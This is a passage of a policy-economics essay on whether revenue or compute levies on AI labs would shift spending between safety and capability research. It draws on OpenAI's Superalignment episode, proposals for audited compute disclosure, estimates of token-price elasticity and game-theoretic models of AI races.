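In July 2023, OpenAI promised more for safety than any lab has reported spending. It set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over the next four years.

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had already secured, so the amount was fixed and would not grow with later purchases. Suppose a lab has secured 100 chips and its stock then doubles every year. If the safety team keeps 20 chips throughout, its share falls from 20 percent in the first year to 10 percent in the second, 5 percent in the third and 2.5 percent in the fourth. The pledge could also be met with a much smaller allocation. If "20 percent" meant the work that 20 chips do in one year, spread evenly over four years, the team would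 have only 5 chips at a time.

The arrangement lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get the compute it needed. *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the team, reported the same month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and had never given it anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI published no usage records that would let an outsider check these accounts.

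OpenAI continued to do safety research after the team closed, so the episode does not show that its overall safety share fell. It is still good evidence that managers treated this compute as discretionary. The episode happened without a levy, while OpenAI was growing fast.

### Papers, staff and grades

Without direct figures, people have tried to infer labs' priorities from their papers. Publication records are free and go back for years, but labs rarely publish research that would help a competitor build a better model. Suppose a lab runs 20 safety projects and 180 capability projects, and publishes 15 of each. Safety would be half of its papers but a tenth of its projects. If a levy made the lab more secretive about capabilities, safety's share of its papers would rise even if the lab did no more safety work.

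The count also depends on which website is used. Some of Anthropic's safety work appears only on a separate alignment site, so a count based on its main research page would miss it. Google DeepMind publishes many papers on subjects such as biology and weather. These make safety look like a smaller part of its output, but they are little evidence about its work on language models.

Headcounts avoid some of these problems and capture research that needs many people but few chips. But job titles are vague, and the same engineer may work on both a model's reliability and its coding ability.

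Headcounts are also becoming less informative as AI does more of the research. According to IT之家, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Some safety work already needs few people. Anthropic's monitoring system, which can block dangerous actions by its AI agents, covered more than a billion agent decisions in August, while a separate review of completed work sends only about 50 conversation records a week to human reviewers. Counting only the reviewers would miss nearly all of this effort.

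The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades each company on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The grades can show that a company has stopped testing its models or weakened its stated policies. They don't measure spending, and a lab could cut its alignment team by a third without changing any policy the panel reads.

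Epoch AI's estimates of research compute are the closest thing to a lab's research budget. Repeated estimates could show whether a levy had reduced a lab's total research. But Epoch AI does not divide OpenAI's $5bn of research compute in 2024 between safety and capabilities. Applying Anthropic's 6 percent to that figure would give $300m for safety, but there is no good reason to assume that OpenAI made the same choices two years earlier.

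### Detecting a change after a levy

Regular compute reports would help far more than any of these indirect measures. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that labs publish how they divide their compute and that outside auditors verify it. He aims to make a slowdown of AI development enforceable, but the same reports could also show how a levy affects that division. Auditors would have to check that a lab uses its disclosed compute as it claims and that it has no undisclosed compute. The second check would matter most under a compute levy, which gives a lab a reason to hide chips or rent them in another country.

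Dean and Larsen describe how labs could report their compute use. A lab would log every job, recording which chips it used, how long it ran and who started it. The lab would convert different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs into capability work and other work, and estimate how much compute stood idle. About every two weeks, it would publish the totals with an estimated error rate, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capability work.

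They believe that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a lab tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the audits could confirm a large cut in capability research but would track safety research poorly, because it takes only 4 percent of compute in their invented report. Even if the safety budget halved, the change would be smaller than the error.

The definition of safety work would also have to stay the same. Where the line falls is partly a matter of judgement. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count doubtful work as capability research than miss some capability research. This would underestimate safety work, but an underestimate that stays equally large would not hide a levy's effect. Their willingness to ignore work that uses little compute is a bigger problem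 here, because it could leave out safety researchers who mostly need time and salaries. A researcher would therefore need figures for money and staff as well.

Even honest reports would take time to give an answer. Take the earlier case in which the example lab meets a $1bn levy by cutting $300m from safety research and $700m from capability research, and suppose that compute fell in proportion. The safety share of compute would fall from 5.66 to 4.99 percent, or by 0.67 percentage points. Suppose also that the weekly share normally varied by about one point around its average, an invented figure. The number of weeks needed on each side of the levy would be:

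2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 ÷ 0.67)² ≈ 35

This is a standard formula for comparing two averages. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a change where there is none to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. The formula treats each week as independent, but research projects last for months, so neighbouring weeks would resemble each other and the researcher would need more than 35 weeks.

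To measure a levy's effect on safety spending, researchers would need spending reports from well before the levy began, and preferably from before it looked likely to pass, because labs might change their plans in advance. They would also need figures from labs that did not have to pay it. If safety's share of spending fell from 6 to 5 percent at a taxed lab and from 6 to 5.5 percent at an untaxed one, the levy could reasonably account for half a percentage point of the taxed lab's fall. The other half would probably have happened anyway. This comparison would be less reliable with only a handful of large labs, and an untaxed lab might change its own research in response to a weakened competitor.

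New safety laws could also confuse the comparison. Suppose a lab spends $0.8bn on required safety work and $1.2bn on discretionary safety research. In the year a levy begins, a new testing law raises the lab's required spending to $1.1bn, and the lab cuts its discretionary spending to $1bn. Its total safety spending rises by $100m, even though its discretionary spending falls by $200m.

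## Does a tax on revenue give a lab a reason to change its mix?

Without before-and-after accounts from a taxed lab, a levy's effect has to be inferred from how it would change the gain from each kind of research. A revenue levy doesn't change the relative cost of safety and capabilities research, but it can still change the mix. It lowers the reward for work that brings in sales, which tends to raise the safety share. It also takes cash that might have paid for work that doesn't bring in sales, which may well reduce that share.

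### A profit tax that changes nothing

Economists usually start from a tax on pure profit that lets a company deduct all of its costs immediately. The company then keeps a fixed fraction of whatever it gains:

gain after tax = (1 − tax rate) × (sales − costs)

Suppose the example lab could spend $100m on a research project that would bring in $120m. A 21 percent tax on profit cuts the gain from $20m to $15.8m, so the project is still worth doing. A project that would bring in only $90m loses $10m before tax. The lab can deduct that loss from its other profits and save $2.1m in tax, but it would still lose $7.9m, so it turns the project down. The tax shrinks gains and losses without reversing them. A lab that chose all its research for profit would therefore choose the same projects with or without the tax, and its safety share would not change.

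Real tax law only partly meets these conditions. According to the Tax Foundation, US companies can fully deduct wages, and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act extended the same treatment to short-lived assets, but most long-lived assets are still treated less favourably. So researchers' salaries meet the conditions and chips probably do too, but data-centre buildings probably don't.

Losses are a bigger problem. A $100m project with an even chance of bringing in $210m or nothing has an average gain of $5m. With full deductions, a 21 percent tax reduces that to $3.95m. But a lab with no other profits has nothing to deduct a loss from. It would keep $86.9m after a success and lose the whole $100m after a failure, for an average loss of $6.55m. It can usually carry the loss forward, which reduces the effect if it later makes a profit.

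The benchmark also assumes that a lab can raise money for any project worth doing and that its managers care only about profit. Both assumptions are doubtful for discretionary safety research.

### When the tax falls on sales

A revenue levy multiplies only the sales:

gain after levy = (1 − levy rate) × sales − costs

A revenue levy doesn't change researchers' salaries or the price of chips, so the price of safety research relative to capability research stays the same. But the levy raises the sales a project needs to be worth its cost.

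The example lab spends $12bn to serve customers who pay $50bn, or 24 cents for each dollar of sales. A $100m research project that brings in $140m of sales therefore adds $33.6m in serving costs, which leaves a gain of $6.4m. A 5 percent levy on revenue takes $7m, turning that gain into a loss of $0.6m. The levy raises the sales a $100m project needs to break even from about $132m to about $141m, which gives the lab a reason to drop projects with sales between those two figures.

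Research into whether a future model might deceive its developers brings in no sales, so the levy doesn't reduce its return. If managers thought it was worth $100m before, the levy gives them no reason to change their minds. Suppose, as an invented figure, that projects in the $132m to $141m band make up 5 percent of the example lab's capability research. If the lab dropped them and kept safety spending at $2bn, capability research would fall to $23.75bn and the safety share would rise from 7.4 to 7.8 percent.

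The levy reduces the return on safety work that helps to sell the product, such as making a model more reliable, just as it reduces the return on any new feature. It also weakens the motive to protect existing sales. If a safety scandal would cost the example lab $1bn of sales, the lab loses $760m after serving costs without the levy and $710m with it, so preventing the scandal is worth about 7 percent less. If half of the lab's safety research were of this commercial kind and shrank by 5 percent along with capability research, the safety share would rise only to 7.6 percent and safety spending would fall by $50m.

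Nobody knows how many projects are barely worth funding, so that a revenue tax could tip the decision. A lab that believes the winner of the AI race will take most of the market expects enormous returns from capability research, and a tax of a few percent on future sales would hardly change its plans. The effect is probably larger for routine product improvements, where a lab can forecast sales.

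With full deductions, a profit tax should discourage less research than a revenue levy that raises the same amount. Irwin and colleagues would partly disagree. They rate the risk to innovation as high for corporation tax and low for a token tax, partly because their token tax would apply only to final consumption and so, they argue, avoid distorting AI development. Their tax would leave the cost of development unchanged, but labs develop models largely to sell them, so taxing the sales makes development less valuable.

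### Safety bought out of surplus

A lab's managers may value discretionary safety research and pay for it out of surplus, much as a household gives to charity partly according to what it has left after the bills.

The example lab has $7bn left after every cost except safety research. It spends $2bn of that on safety and keeps $5bn. Suppose its managers always spend two-sevenths of what is left on safety. A 5 percent levy on revenue takes $2.5bn and leaves $4.5bn to divide. Safety then gets about $1.29bn, and the safety share falls to 4.9 percent, even though spending on capability research is unchanged.

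Under the same rule, a profit tax would leave safety spending at $2bn. It would reduce what the owners keep, but safety research is deductible, so each extra dollar of it would cost them only 79 cents. With this particular split, the two effects cancel exactly. A revenue levy offers no such discount, because the lab owes $2.5bn whether it spends $2bn on safety or nothing.

The rule is only an illustration. A lab might well let its surplus fall and leave research spending alone, or it might pay the levy with money from investors. An investor who expects the lab to be worth far more in five years has little reason to insist that it recover the levy from this year's research budget. In that case, discretionary safety research need not fall.

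But investors are least willing to fund a lab when its prospects have worsened, which is also when its surplus is smallest. They may also want a promise of faster growth, which makes their money easier to spend on a new model than on interpretability. So the cash effect depends less on the size of the levy than on whether the lab can find money elsewhere in the year the levy is due.

### How much would customers pay?

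The lab loses less cash if it can raise prices. To keep the same revenue per token after a 5 percent levy, it would have to raise them by 5.3 percent (1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.053). It would then lose some customers, and how many depends on how sensitive they are to price.

The best-known estimates come from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Several companies often run the same open model there at different prices, so the researchers could compare sales of an identical product. In their preferred estimate, a company that raised its price by 1 percent sold about 1.11 percent fewer tokens. The standard error is 0.22, so the plausible range is roughly 0.7 to 1.5 percent.

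That probably overstates the response to a levy on every lab. A customer who leaves one supplier of an open model can get the same model from another, so a supplier can lose sales without total demand falling. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect total demand to respond much less, at least in the short run. They leave the long run open because firms take time to decide how much to use AI. They also warn that OpenRouter's software chooses the supplier for some requests, partly by price, so some of the measured response may not reflect customers' choices.

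*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper, comes closer to the case of a large lab because it includes closed models, which only their developer and its partners can sell. Lisk grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value tiers, and found that a 1 percent higher price for a tier went with 0.78 percent fewer tokens. He cannot observe the size of the total market, and the figure rises to 1.10 percent if he assumes a smaller one. His firmer finding is that customers rarely switch between closed and open models. When one product's price rose by 10 percent, use of each rival of the same type rose by 1.3 percent on average, and use of each rival of the other type rose by less than 0.1 percent.

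OpenAI's discounts in the summer of 2026 suggest that customers respond more strongly to price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of the Terra model rose 5.6-fold during a promotion that soon took 60 percent off the price. Use of Luna, at 90 percent off, rose 13.8-fold. These work out to responses of about 1.9 and 1.1 percent for each 1 percent change in price. But a well-advertised sale of new models is a poor guide to the effect of a small permanent price rise. About three-quarters of the two models' gain in market share also came from other labs, and customers could not avoid a levy on every lab by switching between them.

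The table shows what the example lab would lose if it raised its prices by 5.3 percent to cover the levy. It assumes that the lab saves the cost of serving the customers who leave.

| Tokens lost per 1 percent price rise | Total tokens lost | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 percent (invented, for a levy on all labs) | 1.6 percent | $0.6bn |
| 0.78 percent | 4.1 percent | $1.6bn |
| 1.11 percent | 5.8 percent | $2.2bn |
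| 1.9 percent | 10.0 percent | $3.8bn |

Paying the levy without raising prices would cost the lab $2.5bn. Passing it on in full can still be expensive, and if customers cut their usage by more than about 1.25 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, the lab would do better to leave its prices alone. If they cut it by less than 1 percent, the lab could raise its prices even without a levy and take in more money while serving fewer tokens. Labs do not do this, which suggests that they are pricing for growth or expect customers to respond more strongly over time.

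All three sets of estimates come from one marketplace, OpenRouter. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, calculate that it carries about 2 percent of the world's token use and probably has a disproportionate share of developers and sophisticated users. Those customers can switch models easily, unlike a bank that has spent a year building a system around one model. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter's traffic, finds that demand is insensitive to price overall, with businesses paying high prices for critical tasks while hobbyists and some developers look for the cheapest model. The true response for a lab with mostly corporate customers may therefore be weaker than these estimates.

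Demand is only half of the matter. In a competitive market, the standard formula for the customers' part of a small tax is:

pass-through = supply response ÷ (supply response + demand response)

With a demand response of 0.78, customers would pay 56 percent of the levy if sellers cut supply by 1 percent for each 1 percent drop in their after-levy revenue per token, and 79 percent if sellers cut it by 3 percent. Customers would pay nothing if sellers kept supply unchanged. These estimates are rough because they assume perfect competition, while the market has only a few large labs. They still show why pass-through could be small at first, while a lab has chips it has already paid for, and larger once it can order fewer.

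Customers might not notice the increase if prices are falling anyway. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the price firms effectively paid for tokens fell by 41 percent between March and September 2026. A lab that would have cut a price from $5 to $4 could cut it to $4.21 instead. It would probably do this when launching a new model, since Demirer and colleagues found that closed models mostly keep their launch price.

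### Would chips move from customers to research?

A lab owes a revenue levy when it uses its chips to serve paying customers, but not when it uses them to train or test models. The levy makes serving customers less profitable, so a lab with one pool of chips might move some of them to both safety and capabilities research. This is an inference from how such levies work, and no one has observed a lab doing it.

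The shift happens only if the levy exempts internal use. Casar's tax would do this if it covers only what AI companies sell, which is how he describes it in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog. Korinek and Lockwood argue in *Future tax policy* that a good AI tax must distinguish final services from productive investment. A lab's research looks much more like investment, which is a reason to exempt it.

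This reasoning is incomplete because research pays off largely through later sales, which a permanent levy would also tax. Suppose the example lab's least valuable dollar of compute earns $1.50 from customers and would be worth $1.50 in research. If all the research value comes from later sales, a 5 percent levy reduces both figures to $1.425, and the lab has no reason to shift compute to research. But if 50 cents of the research value comes from something the levy does not tax, such as a model that speeds up the lab's own work, research is still worth $1.45, so the lab shifts that compute to research.

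Casar's sliding rates could have the opposite effect. A lab that expects AI to raise unemployment would also expect a higher tax rate later. If it expected to pay 10 percent on later sales and 5 percent on current sales, the research would be worth $1.35, and the lab would do better to serve customers now.

A lab short of cash also has a reason to move chips from research to serving customers. The example lab averages $4.17 in sales per dollar of customer compute, so it could cover the whole $2.5bn levy by moving about $0.63bn of compute out of research, if there were enough unmet demand at current prices. That is 3 percent of its research compute but more than half of what its safety research uses. The levy might therefore lead a rich lab to do slightly more research and a poor one to do less.

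Any shift into research at a 5 percent rate is likely to be small. Moving $500m of compute would cost the lab as much as $2.1bn in sales to save about $104m in levy, so only chips that earn far less than average could be worth moving. Labs have also faced much larger price changes. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices fell in 2026 while chip rental prices rose. Part of the fall in token prices may reflect more efficient models, which earn more tokens from each chip, but labs that kept serving customers through a 41 percent price fall seem unlikely to stop because of a 5 percent levy.

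If chips did move to research, safety would not necessarily benefit. If the example lab divided the $500m as it divides its research compute now, safety research would get $28m and capability research would get $472m, almost 17 times as much. Safety's share of research compute would stay at 5.7 percent. If all $500m went to capability research, that share would fall to 5.5 percent.

### The example lab under a 5 percent levy

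The example lab owes 5% of its $50bn revenue, or $2.5bn, which is half of its surplus and more than its entire safety budget. In the table, the lab passes none of the tax on to customers. Where it cuts research, it cuts enough to keep the surplus at $5bn.

| How the lab responds | Safety research | Capability research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a smaller surplus | $2.00bn | $25.00bn | 7.4 percent |
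| Cuts all research in proportion | $1.81bn | $22.69bn | 7.4 percent |
| Drops weak capability projects only | $2.00bn | $22.50bn | 8.2 percent |
| Cuts discretionary safety first | $1.00bn | $23.50bn | 4.1 percent |

A proportional cut reduces every research budget by 9.3 percent, so safety research loses about $0.19bn and its share does not change. In the last row, managers first stop $1bn of discretionary safety research, then cut the other $1.5bn from capability research. This halves the safety budget and reduces the capability budget by 6 percent.

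Pass-through helps safety research much less if managers cut discretionary safety spending first. Suppose higher prices reduced the lab's loss from $2.5bn to $1bn. A proportional cut would then take only $74m from safety research, but these managers would still take the whole $1bn from it and nothing from capability research. The safety share would fall to 3.8 percent, lower than without any pass-through. Pass-through would reduce the cut to safety research only if it brought the lab's loss below $1bn.

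The size of the cut also depends on whether the lab can deduct the levy from taxable profit. If it can, cutting $2.5bn of research restores its surplus both before and after profit tax. If it cannot, as in Schatz's draft, it has to cut about $3.2bn ($2.5bn ÷ 0.79) to keep the same surplus after tax, because each dollar it saves on research raises its taxable profit.

The row that applies depends first on whether the lab needs to cut research at all. For Anthropic, which has large cash reserves, the first row looks most likely today. That row probably also applies to a lab that relies on investors, as long as they are eager to keep funding it. If a lab has neither source of money, whether it makes the proportional cut or the safety-first cut depends on how it sets its budgets. A percentage fixed in advance would protect the safety team's share. A team that has to ask for chips and staff each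 quarter is more exposed, as the reported experience of OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests.

Compute contracts could lower the safety share of spending even if managers tried to be fair. A lab may be able to cut only salaries and other non-compute costs in a bad year, because much of its compute is committed in advance. These costs make up 40 percent of the example lab's safety spending but 20 percent of its capability spending. Cutting them by the same percentage in both areas to save $2.5bn would take $345m from safety research and $2.16bn from capability research, and the safety share would fall to 6.8 percent.

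## Does a tax on compute fall harder on safety or on capability work?

Unlike a revenue levy, a compute levy makes experiments more expensive, especially those that use a lot of chips. At the example lab, capability research uses proportionally more compute than safety research, so the levy makes safety research relatively cheaper. The resulting shift in the lab's mix is small, and it would reverse if safety research were the more compute-intensive of the two.

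### A 10 percent levy at the example lab

Capability research costs the example lab $25bn, of which 80 percent is compute. A 10 percent levy on compute adds $2bn to that bill, so the same research costs 8 percent more. Safety research costs $2bn, of which 60 percent is compute, so it becomes 6 percent more expensive. Relative to capability research, safety research is then about 1.9 percent cheaper than before:

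1.06 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 0.981

How much a change in relative costs shifts the lab's mix of safety and capability work depends on the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which the ratio of safety work to capability work rises when safety becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to capability. For left and right shoes, the elasticity is zero, because nobody buys an extra left shoe when left shoes become cheaper. It is low for tests that a lab runs on every new model before release, since a lab that builds fewer models needs fewer tests. It is higher for researchers who could work on either safety or capabilities.

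Nobody has measured this elasticity at an AI lab, so the table shows results for three possible values. The results assume a fixed lab research budget of $27bn, including the levy, and value work at pre-levy prices.

| Elasticity | Safety work | Capability work | Safety share of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | $2.00bn | $25.00bn | 7.41 percent |
| 0.5 | $1.87bn | $23.16bn | 7.47 percent |
| 1 | $1.89bn | $23.15bn | 7.54 percent |
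| 2 | $1.92bn | $23.12bn | 7.67 percent |

Even at an elasticity of 2, the safety share rises by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and the lab does 4 percent less safety work than before. Measured as a share of spending, including the levy, safety falls to 7.34 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, because the lab pays more for each unit of capability work.

The levy on all of the example lab's compute would be $3.32bn, about two-thirds of its normal surplus. At an elasticity of 1, cutting an extra $37m from safety research, about 1 percent of the levy, would cancel the price effect and return the safety share to 7.41 percent. The cash effect could therefore easily outweigh the price effect at a lab short of money.

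If the compute proportions were reversed, at 80 percent for safety and 60 percent for capability, safety research would become about 1.9 percent more expensive relative to capability research. At an elasticity of 1, safety's share of the work would fall to 7.28 percent.

### How much compute does safety research need?

The evidence that safety research uses proportionally less compute than capability research is weak. Anthropic has said that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, and it puts safety's share of compute at 6 percent. Comparing that share with safety's share of research salaries would show which work is more compute-heavy, but Anthropic appears not to have published the salary figure. Safety would be less compute-heavy than capability research if it took 10 percent of salaries, but more compute-heavy if it took 3 percent.

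How hard a compute tax falls on safety work also depends on the project. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that some safety research needs large amounts of compute, for experiments or to monitor models while they run. A team studying a small model's inner workings may need very little.

Capability research also varies in how much compute it needs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a language model. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year. If that trend continued and safety research's compute needs grew more slowly, the price effect would increasingly favour safety. But Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically, and a 10 percent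 levy is much milder than a strict limit.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are changing these proportions. A compute levy applies to the chips that run an agent but not to the salary of a researcher doing the same work.

Suppose the example lab replaced half of its non-compute research spending with agents, at the same total cost. Compute would rise from 60 to 80 percent of the cost of safety research and from 80 to 90 percent of the cost of capability research. A 10 percent levy would then make safety research only 0.9 percent cheaper relative to capability research, about half the original effect. If agents did everything, compute would be the entire cost of both kinds of research and the price effect would disappear. If the lab automated only its safety research, the effect would disappear sooner.

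### A model of labs in a race

So far the example lab has had no competitors. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that compete for a prize when a disaster at one lab can hurt them all. Each lab buys compute at a given price and divides it between safety and performance, meaning how capable its model is. Compute is the only input, so a levy raises the cost of both by the same percentage and there is no price effect. The split can still change, because the levy affects how capable the labs' models become and how dangerous the race is.

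The model turns compute into performance and safety as follows:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the lab is. The exponents α and β describe how quickly results improve with more compute. With an exponent of 0.5, a lab needs four times the compute to double its results. The exponent θ describes how much harder it is to make a more capable model safe. At θ = 0 capability has no effect on safety, while at θ = 1 doubling a model's performance halves its safety unless the lab spends more on safety.

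A lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a lab with a performance of 3 against a rival's 1 has a 75 percent chance of winning. Its safety score, s, is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster. A score of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90 percent chance. In the main version of the model, any lab can cause a disaster, so if two labs each score 9, the chance that neither causes one is 81 percent. In another version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

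If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1 and the others get nothing. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every lab suffers a loss, d. Every lab pays for its compute either way. The labs choose at the same time, and Jensen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, where no lab could do better by changing only its own choice.

For identical labs, cheaper compute makes disaster less likely if θ is less than α ÷ β. A levy makes compute more expensive, so it makes disaster less likely in the opposite case:

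θ > α ÷ β

If a lab multiplies both its safety compute and its performance compute by c, its safety score is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, doubling all compute raises the score by 19 percent if θ is 0.5. If θ is 2, the score falls by 29 percent, because the extra capability creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. A levy leads labs to buy less compute, so it lowers the score in the first case and raises it in the second.

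The same equations show how labs would split their compute. For two identical labs, either of which could cause a disaster:

safety compute ÷ performance compute = α(½ + d) ÷ β[¼(1 + s) − θ(½ + d)]

A higher safety score, s, makes this ratio smaller. When disaster is already unlikely, more safety work reduces the risk only slightly, so a lab puts more of its compute into winning the race. The safety share can therefore fall when a levy makes the race safer. The table shows the effect of a 10 percent rise in the price of compute, using invented values: α and β are 0.5, d is zero, and A is set so that each lab starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster.

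| θ | Each lab's chance of avoiding disaster | Safety share of its compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls from 90.0 to 89.8 percent | Rises from 18.2 to 18.4 percent |
| 1 | Stays at 90.0 percent | Stays at 20.0 percent |
| 2 | Rises from 90.0 to 90.2 percent | Falls from 25.0 to 24.4 percent |

At θ = 2, the levy leads labs to build weaker models that are easier to make safe, so the labs need a smaller share of compute for safety. Someone who looked only at that share would wrongly conclude that the levy had done harm. At θ = 0.5, they would wrongly conclude that it had helped.

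Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly with size, as an example of conditions in which cheaper compute could help safety. But teaching a chatbot to refuse harmful requests is weak evidence about how hard it is to control a system that understands its work better than its supervisors do. If control becomes much harder as models improve, θ is high and a levy on every lab should help safety a little.

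### When labs differ or only one of them pays

Jensen and colleagues also change the price of compute for one lab while keeping its rival's price constant. As the lab's price falls from a high level, the chance of avoiding disaster falls at first, unless θ is low. Once compute is nearly free for that lab, the chance approaches 100 percent, as long as the labs would lose a lot in a disaster. The favoured lab is then so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety.

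Their result also suggests that a levy on only one lab may make disaster slightly less likely if the labs are close competitors and θ is fairly high. But if one lab is so dominant that it can be careful, taxing it could make disaster more likely by narrowing its lead over its rival.

Taxing one lab has the same effect as taxing both and giving the other a subsidy that cancels its tax, so Jensen and colleagues' results on subsidies help show which labs should be exempt. In their example, one lab gets twice as much performance from the same compute, and a subsidised lab pays half the normal price for compute. If θ is moderately high, subsidising only the stronger lab is safest. If θ is higher still, subsidising neither is safest. If θ is low and either lab could cause a disaster, subsidising the stronger lab is worse than subsidising the weaker one, because the weaker lab cuts corners on safety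 as it falls further behind.

Exempting small labs from a levy could therefore backfire when θ is high, because it would bring them closer to the leader and put the leader under more pressure to race. But the levy would also reduce the leader's own compute, which works in the other direction, so the overall effect is uncertain.

In the model, exempting the most careful lab from the tax reliably helps only if its rival thinks safety is far easier to achieve than the careful lab does, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If their views differ modestly, the exemption often makes disaster more likely, because the less careful lab takes more risks to keep up and the careful lab may be unable to make up for them. If the careful lab differs instead because it expects to lose more from a disaster, it is often better to help its rival, because a careful lab that is behind will not cut safety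 as much as its rival would.

Some experimental evidence suggests that losing ground makes people take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a simplified AI race and let them choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so. But a player in a short game has no safety staff, regulators or customers, so the experiment doesn't show how much a company would cut safety spending.

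### How rivals respond

In Jensen and colleagues' model, labs can buy as much compute as they want at the going price. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm instead has limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Each wants to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, but all of them suffer if AGI leads to catastrophe.

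Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The effect on the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on the number of firms. In a small market, each firm expects to gain from AGI, and extra resources can reduce the risk because firms spend part of the extra on safety. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, and extra resources increase the risk.

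A levy that takes resources away should therefore delay AGI in either case, but in a small market it could also make AGI more dangerous. The abstract doesn't specify the critical number or whether today's industry is above or below it. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda says that the answer "isn't always to tax or restrict resources" and suggests limiting the number of competitors, then supporting those that remain.

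The same article explains that if one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too. A levy on one lab would only partly serve as such a commitment. It might slow the lab, but it wouldn't commit the lab to more safety work, and competitors could expect the lab to speed up again once it found more money.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much rival labs would slow down if one lab did. It models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main example, each lab uses half its compute for capability research, and they finish in 18 months. If one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. If one lab slows slightly, the others do not respond at all.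 A modest levy on one lab is closer to a slight slowdown, so its rivals would probably not change their research.

Gan's formula also gives a rough estimate of how much time a compute levy would gain. If a lab responded to a 10 percent levy by keeping its spending the same and buying 9 percent less compute, it would finish in about 18.5 months instead of 18. If only one of the three labs paid the levy, its chance of winning would fall from 33.3 to 32.4 percent. Both effects are small, even for the lab that pays.

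The lab could also avoid the delay by moving chips from serving customers to capability research. Raising capability research from 50 to 55 percent of its smaller stock of chips would restore its original speed. In Gan's model the lab would do this, because sales during the race don't count towards its payoff. A real lab would lose revenue, so it would probably avoid only part of the delay.

A much heavier levy might not end the race either. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while the safe level of AI rises at a steady rate. Firms that are tied both pause if they are only slightly above the safe level and both race if they are far above it. If danger rises in proportion to how far the firms are above the safe level, racing remains possible even when that level rises almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. A levy that slowed the firms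 to nearly the pace of safety research could therefore still leave them racing.

### What the race models leave out

Jensen and colleagues find their equilibria by computer, repeatedly adjusting each lab's choice in response to the others' until no choice changes. They check most of their claims at selected values instead of proving them, and call these claims robust observations. Jensen is cautious about using the results for policy, and his summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, says that changing prices alone does not look especially promising.

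One reason for caution is that the model treats technology as fixed, so expensive compute never leads a lab to find a more efficient training method. If labs respond to a levy by learning to do the same research with fewer chips, they will keep that knowledge even if the government repeals the levy. Over a few years, these efficiency gains could undo much of the slowdown. Safety researchers would benefit from them too, but a lab that spends most of its research money on capabilities would probably look for savings in that work first.

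The labs in Jensen and colleagues' model also never run out of cash. They buy compute as long as the expected gain justifies the price, which may suit a lab with Anthropic's reserves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume limited resources, which better fits a lab whose investors refuse to provide more money. Neither account of a levy covers a lab that closes because it can't pay. Jensen and colleagues exclude closures, but a closure could make the race safer in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where firms shift resources from safety to speed when there are more of them.

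The tax would not cover some rivals. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one. If a 10 percent levy led American companies to hold 9 percent less compute, the ratio would fall to about 8.2 to one. AI Futures Project argues that slower American progress would also give Chinese labs weaker models to learn from and less valuable technology to steal. On these figures, a 10 percent levy seems unlikely to end the US lead.

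### Training runs, all compute or chips?

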